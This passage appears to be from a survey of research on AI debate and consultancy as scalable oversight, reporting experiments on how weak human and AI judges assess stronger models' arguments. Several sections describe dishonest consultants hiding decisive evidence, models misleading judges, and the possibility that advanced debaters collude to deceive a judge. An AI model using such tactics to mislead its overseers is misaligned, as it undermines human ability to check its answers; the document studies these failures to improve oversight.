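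The researchers next had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters had a higher rating. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both answers, but their advantage was larger when they defended the correct one. The researchers had not used the answer key to make the debaters more persuasive, so the truth seems to have been easier to argue for on these questions.

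Judges' accuracy fell, by contrast, as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so choosing among many arguments helped them most when they defended wrong answers, because it let them try deceptive approaches.

Stronger debaters may not always make the judge more accurate. Human judges, like AI judges, were less accurate with weaker debaters, but their accuracy was very similar with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, whose ratings differed by 139 points. People and AI judges may find different things persuasive. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

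### Consultants who have to defend the wrong answer

In consultancy, a model defending a wrong answer can choose which parts of the story to quote, and no opponent quotes the rest. A judge who sees no evidence against the answer can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. This was the main problem in both experiments. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of mistaken consultancies the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues found the same in 74%.

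Khan and colleagues' AI judge also trusted consultants far too much. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, it agreed with the strongest ones more than 90% of the time. If 50 of 100 consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge who agrees with 90 of them can reject at most ten wrong answers, so it can get at most 60 right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their own judge on human verdicts to make it less trusting. With much smaller models as debaters and consultants, it scored 68% in consultancy and 77% in debate, a gap of nine points compared with 22 for Khan and colleagues' judge.

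A more basic objection is that nobody would assign a consultant its answer in practice. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that picks its own answer and is rewarded for convincing the judge. Even a model that wanted to deceive the judge would then have a reason to pick whichever answer was easier to defend. If the correct answer is usually easier to defend, the model will usually argue for it. Assigned consultancy loses this advantage because it makes the model defend the less convincing answer half the time. Roger gave a 70% chance that a model trained in open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY.

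One commenter replied that a non-expert judge may find a false argument as convincing as a true one. A model could give such a judge a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one proof may accept it even if it is wrong. In a debate, the judge hears both and knows that one must be wrong.

Kenton and colleagues' results support both sides. On QuALITY and two other tasks with a hidden text, they looked at the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant was right in 88% of these, and judges were more accurate than in debates where one side was arguing for the answer it would have chosen. But when the consultant was wrong, judges noticed much less often than in debate. Open consultancy did well here because the consultant was usually right, and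 its advantage would shrink on questions where the consultant was wrong more often. The experiment does not settle Roger's prediction, because Kenton and colleagues prompted their models and did not train them to convince the judge.

### Letting the judge ask questions

Khan and colleagues tested whether questions from the judge help expose a dishonest debater. They compared ordinary debate, in which judges read a finished transcript, with interactive debate, in which judges could comment or ask questions after each round. Human judges were equally accurate in both, while AI judges were slightly less accurate in interactive debate. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who asks questions can direct the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain.

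The human experiment could have missed a small benefit. The 953 judgments covered four protocols, so each had about 240. At that size, the difference between two accuracies near 88% has a margin of error of about six points, and probably more, because the judges all answered the same 47 questions. But Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in a preliminary run in 2026 with a much newer model, Qwen3.5-122B, and they left judges' questions out of their main experiment.

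The most likely explanation is that the judge doesn't know what to ask. Someone who has never read the story can ask whether any passage contradicts an answer, but a capable opposing debater can quote one without being asked, so the judge's questions may add little. Debaters rarely caused the problem by ignoring questions, since Khan and colleagues blamed an unanswered question for only 5% of the mistaken verdicts in debates.

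Questions matter more in consultancy, where the judge has no other way to uncover hidden evidence. In one of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, careful questioning brought out the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges became more accurate with more rounds of consultancy, and suggested that asking more questions made the judges less inclined to agree with the consultant. But more rounds also gave the judges more quotations, so the questions may not be what improved their accuracy.

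These experiments tested only one kind of cross-examination by the judge, in which the debaters saw the whole transcript and could make each answer fit what they had already said. Questioning a saved copy of the debater, as Barnes and Christiano proposed, would prevent this and might work better. But the judge would still have to choose the question, which the other debater does in Barnes and Christiano's proposal.

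### Finding evidence or reasoning about it

The main doubt about these results is whether debate helped judges reason or just supplied them with the right passages. The experiments suggest that the quotations accounted for most of the benefit, although *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which used the same design, assumes that hiding the story makes the verdict depend more on the quality of the debaters' reasoning.

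Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Letting debaters explain their quotations in their own words helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Arguments had similarly lowered accuracy for Parrish and colleagues' judges two years earlier. Khan and colleagues also surveyed 16 human judges, and 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

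Arnesen and colleagues tested the value of rebuttals more directly. In double consultancy, where neither side sees the other's case, the judge's accuracy was 75%, only two points lower than in debate. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate, which allowed no replies, as after two. Either the models were not refuting each other well, or the judge was not using their refutations. The debaters were small models, and people or stronger models might refute each other better.

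The human debates are harder to explain by the amount of evidence alone, because debaters quoted less of the story than consultants did, yet their judges were more accurate. Debate seems to have helped because the quotations came from both sides. A dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive sentence, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. This helps when the evidence is too long for the judge to read, even if the judge reasons no better than before.

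A debate about a text may be a poor substitute for letting the judge read it. On Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, every AI judge did best when it could read the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was no more accurate after a debate than with no help.

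## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

A person supervising a much more capable AI system may see all of a program's code and still be unable to tell whether the program works. Researchers study this capability gap through debates in which the judge sees the whole problem.

Kenton and colleagues ran debates of this kind on a large scale in 2024. Six of their nine tasks had no text hidden from the judge. Five of these covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and school mathematics, and the sixth used college-level questions with images. Every question had two possible answers. For each mathematics problem, a model wrote 32 short programs, and the researchers kept one that gave the right answer and one that didn't.

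Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. On the five text-only tasks, debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers, but it did not consistently beat the direct-answer baseline:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

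A single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when there are four judges to compare. On the image questions, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, and debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters. That leaves the two judges of intermediate ability, which debate helped slightly or not at all. Three rounds helped no more than one, and asking judges to reason step by step tended to lower their accuracy or leave it unchanged. The researchers suspect that training had prepared the judges to answer questions rather than to judge debates.

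They also compared debate with open consultancy, as they had on the hidden-text tasks. The stronger model chose the right answer 84% of the time on the text-only tasks and 71% of the time on the image questions. In open consultancy, where it had no opponent, it was equally convincing whether right or wrong. In debate, judges again rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. The strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

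### A critic that is free to agree

A debater who has to attack a correct answer can only invent a flaw. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate without this requirement:

1. A model, the proposer, writes an answer.
2. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, says whether it agrees and why.
3. The two argue for two rounds, and in each round neither sees the other's new statement before writing its own.
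4. A weaker judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

They chose these tasks partly because the answer keys were reliable. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Faulty tests caused much of this. One problem asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, both included, but the test required one date fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them but was marked wrong because they failed the test.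 An automated review later flagged 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 problems.

The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) compared with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
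| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

In the three pairings that gained, the main change was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted fell by 7.3 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Claude. For Qwen, this means the judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate.

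The Claude pairing shows what each kind of text did to the judge's errors. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| Judge sees | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 27.7 | 2.5 |
| The answer and one critique | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| The full debate | 18.5 | 0.8 |

The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise right answers that it could not have worked out itself, but it also made wrong answers more convincing. The critic, which was free to agree with the proposer, preserved the benefit for right answers and removed most of the added persuasiveness of wrong ones.

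### Why two pairings gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

The next table has data for testing both. The first two columns give the macro-F1 of the critic and of the judge that saw only the answer, calculated from the published error rates. The last two give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

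| Debaters and judge | Critic | Judge alone | Judge checked after consultancy | Judge checked after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 86 | 66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 74 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 74 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 73 | 79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 74 | 73 | 67% | 53% |

In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of all its branches. The proposer's program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree with that many points. Without a critic, the judge checked that the examples in the problem statement worked and accepted the program. The critic then gave a formula for the smallest possible total. The judge rederived the formula, found that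 a tree with three points must have a total of at least 5, and rejected the program for accepting less.

The gpt-oss judge did no such checking in another problem. For an input of 0, the program should have printed 1 but printed 4. The critic pointed to this input, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. There was no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

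Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either one matters by itself. The gpt-oss critic was also worse than the judge, so checking its claims more carefully might not have helped much. The evidence about checking comes from Claude Opus, which read samples of the verdicts and filled in a questionnaire, and no person checked its ratings. Elasky and colleagues say that with only five pairings, their explanation is a hypothesis. They suggest measuring the critic and the judge on questions with known answers before using debate.

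In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after one critique was within three points of the critic's. Using the critic's verdict without a judge would therefore have worked about as well. A judge that checks claims would be more valuable if the critic were dishonest, but nobody had trained or told these critics to deceive.

### One critique or a whole debate

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later rounds, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of the answers, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. For the Claude pairing, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a single critique.

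This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding that more rounds made no difference. On these tasks, the judge usually had enough information to decide once someone had pointed to a flaw. Rebuttals might still help in other settings, because a model trained to win debates might learn to use them better, and a dishonest critic's claims might need an answer.

Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side did not help. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues used two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own answer. Compared with using a single consultant, this made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's performance and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

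### Stronger and weaker judges

The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues showed the larger Qwen model's debates to a stronger judge and also tried a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the program on an example of its own. The smaller judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one case it claimed that a program overwrote the last item in a list, although the previous line prevented that.

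| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The gain shrank because the judges did better without a critic, while the results after debate hardly changed. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that weakened consultancy. The researchers take 7.3 points as the safer estimate. They did not try a simpler prompt on the puzzles, so those gains may also be too high.

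A larger gap in ability between debaters and judge leaves more room for improvement, but it may also leave the judge unable to check anything. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated debate as a contest that the judge wins by choosing the right answer. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater.

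On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but judges were no easier to mislead when the debaters were more capable. This is probably because the two debaters were equally strong, so any improvement in arguing for the wrong answer was offset by an equal improvement in arguing for the right one. If so, a judge's accuracy depends mostly on its own ability.

Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points in general ability, where voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. Since guessing would succeed 50% of the time, the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate. The estimate is this low even though it allows for a chain of judges, in which each model that passes inspection helps to judge a stronger one.

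Three other tests of oversight had estimated success rates of 9% to 14% at the same gap. In one, a model had to find a back door that another model had hidden in a program. These rates don't show that debate is safer, because guessing gives a judge the right answer half the time in a debate but would almost never succeed in the other tests. All four estimates come from straight lines fitted to the results of models that are now old. The researchers also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

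### Letting the models settle the disagreement

A weak judge may do better if the stronger models can change their minds. In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol in which two models try to find the right answer together:

1. Two consultants answer a multiple-choice question independently and give their reasons. The protocol continues only if they disagree.
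2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds.
5. The judge reads their final answers and reasoning, and gives a verdict.

The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. In one problem, the models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and identify which intermediate result the solution needs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, which is 3 + 3, but never showed how to get from there to 24. Its closest attempt was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. Claude pointed this out, but the rules required GPT-4o to keep defending its answer. The judge chose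 correctly in this debate, and also when the models were free to change their answers.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult questions on which exactly one consultant was right. They compared disagreement resolution with debate twelve times, once for each combination of two pairs of consultants, two weak judges and three sets of questions. Disagreement resolution did better in ten of the comparisons, eight by a statistically significant margin. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

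| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant, before discussion | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did poorly here. One of the two consultants was always right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution did better than that, but slightly worse than always trusting the better consultant.

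To rule out that the discussion favoured the stronger model, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution won eleven of the twelve comparisons and averaged about 59%, so the models moved towards the correct answer more often than away from it. The exception was GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was about 35% because the two usually settled on the wrong answer.

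The judge had very little influence on these results. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers it judged. When both models agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, a judge like this will almost never notice. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared, and debate did about three points better.

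The protocol also depends on the consultants' honesty, which Jiang and colleagues assume. A model trying to mislead the judge could keep defending a false answer and wait for the other to give in. The experiment left out disagreements in which both models are wrong and questions on which they share the same mistake from the start, though both would occur in ordinary use.

### Scoring the reward for honesty

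A protocol can be highly accurate because the models happen to be honest, even if the judge catches no wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* gives the example of a protocol in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a set of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so this protocol would be more than 90% accurate without any oversight.

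The benchmark instead measures how much better a model does with the judge by telling the truth. The researchers run the protocol twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model defends. The agent score difference is

log(probability when the answer is true) − log(probability when the answer is false)

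If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the model, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however honest the model usually is.

The researchers tried this on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and consultants. To avoid infinite scores when a probability is zero, they used a version of the score equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, which ranges from −2 to 2.

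| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge asks questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

After a debate, the judge gave true answers a probability about 70 percentage points higher than false ones. Without any help the gap was 62 points, so debate added seven to nine points. In consultancy the gap was only 14 to 18 points, because the judge believed lying consultants almost as readily as honest ones. The researchers suggest that the exchange of questions and answers made this judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did much less harm.

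The experiment used 100 easy problems and one judge, so it mainly demonstrated the measure. It also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so more skilfully. An average can also hide rare failures. Missing a single piece of malicious code could cause severe damage, so the researchers recommend also looking at the cases where a protocol scores worst.

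## Human judges and what they believed beforehand

A judge who can see the whole problem often has an opinion about it before the debate starts. According to *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate an argument as sounder when it fits what they already believe. This can be reasonable, because one contrary argument should not overturn a well-founded belief, but people may also be protecting a belief that makes them feel good.

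Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is an extended version of one accepted at the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements. The false statement in each pair fits the false general statement.

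One false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably reaches the speed of sound. A related question is about American policy in the 1970s, and its true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. In the debate, one side cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

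Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. It had to keep its arguments consistent with the general statement on its side, and it did not know what the judge believed. The researchers collected 507 judgments, each from a different person. (The group sizes in their tables add up to 493.)

Each judge chose a general statement, then a specific one, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, the judge answered again. The researchers wanted about half the judges to start with the false general belief, so where one group was too large, they dropped some of its responses at random.

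### What people changed their minds about

The p-values in this table include a correction for the number of tests.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 1.0 |

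Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate.

The debate helped most when the judge's general belief was false. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those judges, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges whose general belief was true. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and the judges who started with a false belief were still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

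The last row of the table reports a test of whether corrections carry over to other questions. A judge who had read the debate about American policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because the final accuracy of 58.4% was about the same as in ordinary debate. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so the experiment does not establish this.

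### Could the judges have improved by chance?

A group that starts below 50% will tend to improve even if its members change their answers at random, because more of them have a wrong answer to change. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges (41%) were right. If they had all guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, an increase just over half as large as the observed gain.

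However, only 23 judges changed their answers. If these had been a random selection of the 92, about 13 or 14 would have changed from wrong to right and 9 or 10 from right to wrong, raising accuracy by 4 points instead of 16. A random selection would include four or fewer changes from right to wrong only about once in 170 times. The judges therefore probably did move towards the truth, but the evidence is weaker than the published test suggests, because that test assumes that random changes are equally likely in both directions. A similar correction for multiple tests would also bring the result close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

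The final accuracy is also close to chance, with 53 right answers out of 92 where guessing would give 46. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

The low starting point looks like bad luck, since the other four groups all started between 50.5% and 52.0%. Two of those groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Adding them to the main group gives 324 judges, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. After reading the debate, 58 judges corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one. Random changes would have added less than one point, and 58.6% is clearly better than guessing, with a margin of error of about five points, so ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

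The comparison with consultancy is less certain. Even with all 324 judges, final accuracy is only ten points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a margin of error of about twelve.

### Claims about COVID-19

A year earlier, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people hold much stronger views. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and it could cite reliable and unreliable sources. The judges could ask questions but could not read the sources.

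From a survey of 650 people, the researchers chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. These 68 people judged 448 consultancies, and 51 of them later judged 448 debates.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
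| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues say it helped mainstream judges most, because they were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. But that difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant wrongly contradicted judges who had been right, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics, perhaps because sceptics were slower to trust the consultant.

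The debate judges may also have been better at weighing arguments than the full group that judged the consultancies. The researchers picked these 51 from the original 68 for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and these judges had already practised on the consultancies. They knew little more about the claims at the start (63.2% compared with 61.4%). This selection could explain some of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy. It affects the seven-point rise less, because the rise is measured on the same people before and after each debate, but it might be smaller among less careful judges.

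In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate but not after consultancy with assigned answers. Consultancy also turned right answers into wrong ones more often than debate did. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, this happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. In the 2026 study, the figures were 22.5% and 4.3%. Neither study tested open consultancy, where the consultant would probably have defended the wrong answer less often.

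The studies differ on how much a false belief matters. In the COVID-19 study, sceptics finished almost level with mainstream judges, while in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, judges with false general beliefs finished 26 points behind the others. Much of this difference comes from the questions. Carro and colleagues wrote theirs so that a false general belief would lead to the wrong answer, and judges with such beliefs started at 20.0%. In the COVID-19 study, judges' general views did little to predict whether they would be right about droplets or antibodies, and the sceptics started only two points behind.

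### AI judges that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges. With no belief assigned to them, the five larger models did as follows:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

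Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant. Claude's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

These models had little room to improve. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, which is less than people gained in the main debate group. It also has many more right answers to lose. Claude gave up 17 of its 162 right answers, or 10.5%, and people gave up 4 of their 38, which is also 10.5%. The models differed more in how many errors they corrected:

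| Judge | Wrong answers before | Corrected after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 13 (43%) |
| People, main debate group | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 5 (18%) |

A judge that started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates as people did would gain about 5 points by correcting wrong answers, lose about 9 by giving up right ones, and finish at about 81%. So an AI judge can lose accuracy even if it judges debates as well as people do. The comparison is rough because people had guessed many of their right answers, and may have given them up more easily than a model gives up something it knows.

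Three small open models also lost accuracy, though only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

### Telling an AI judge what to believe

To give the AI judges a lower starting point, Carro and colleagues told each model in its prompt that it held a general belief, which was true half the time. Averaged over both beliefs, the five larger models now started between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001), which is close to the ten points that people gained. The other three hardly changed.

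Debate had opposite effects on some models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when its assigned belief was true and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false, so debate strengthened whichever belief it was given. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

It is hard to tell whether the debates persuaded these models or the models were playing a role. Carro and colleagues prompted them to answer from the assigned belief and not to rely on general knowledge, but also to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as contradictory. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from it.

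Rahman and colleagues got better results when they assigned beliefs to a judge. They gave GPT-4o a persona made from a real participant's background and answers to questions about COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 77.3% of the time with the persona and 69.8% without it, compared with 70.1% for people. The persona included many views, while the 2026 prompts stated a single belief that largely settled the question, which may be why the persona did less damage. It is still unclear why a persona would make a judge more accurate.

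These AI judges also did better after debate than after consultancy, by 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. However, this does not show that they did better with debate than they would have alone. Rahman and colleagues mention in an appendix that Qwen sometimes did better after a debate than with no help, which implies that it did not always do so.

A debater that knows the judge's beliefs could try to exploit them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro and colleagues let models choose which side of a subjective question to defend, and the models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's persona. Rahman and colleagues instead assigned the sides and told the debaters about the judge's persona in some debates. The judge was right in 78.5% of those debates, about the same as when the debaters did not know the persona.

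### Votes and discussions among people

A panel of judges can outvote a member who holds a false belief, but its majority vote is more reliable than a single judge's only if the judges are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with their existing judges by sorting those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculating how each group would have voted.

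| | Right before the debate | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The weighted vote was the most accurate method tried with people, but it got only two more groups right than the unweighted vote did (47 of 72, or 65.3%, compared with 45, or 62.5%). It had the same two-group lead before the debate.

Voting itself seems to have added a few percentage points of accuracy. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. But the majority votes are drawn largely from the same judgments as the individual results, so they are not separate evidence that debate works.

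Weighting by confidence makes sense for human judges, because those who were surest after a debate were more often right. Only 28% of them had a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of that group were right. The AI judges' confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted their assigned belief than on whether it was correct.

Discussion did not help people judge more accurately. In one experiment, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI judges, one on each side. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

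### Panels of AI judges

No group method significantly raised the AI judges' accuracy above its starting point. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote went from 50.5% to 53.8% and a weighted vote from 52.5% to 55.3%. Panels of seven did not gain significantly more.

The design made a large gain unlikely because the researchers gave most members of each panel the same belief, which was true in half the panels and false in the other half. After the debate, three-judge panels with a true majority voted correctly 95.5% of the time and those with a false majority 12.1% of the time, averaging about 54%. The result shows that a vote can't correct a false belief that most of the panel shares. It is weaker evidence about panels of models that nobody has told what to believe.

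When panels of three Claude copies discussed the debate, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree made this worse, and accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it (p = 0.022).

The table shows how often minority judges changed their answer. In panels of Claude copies, they did so more often when their first answer was right than when it was wrong. In mixed panels, which had different models with different personas, they changed more often when their first answer was wrong.

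| | Right minority gave up its answer | Wrong minority corrected its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
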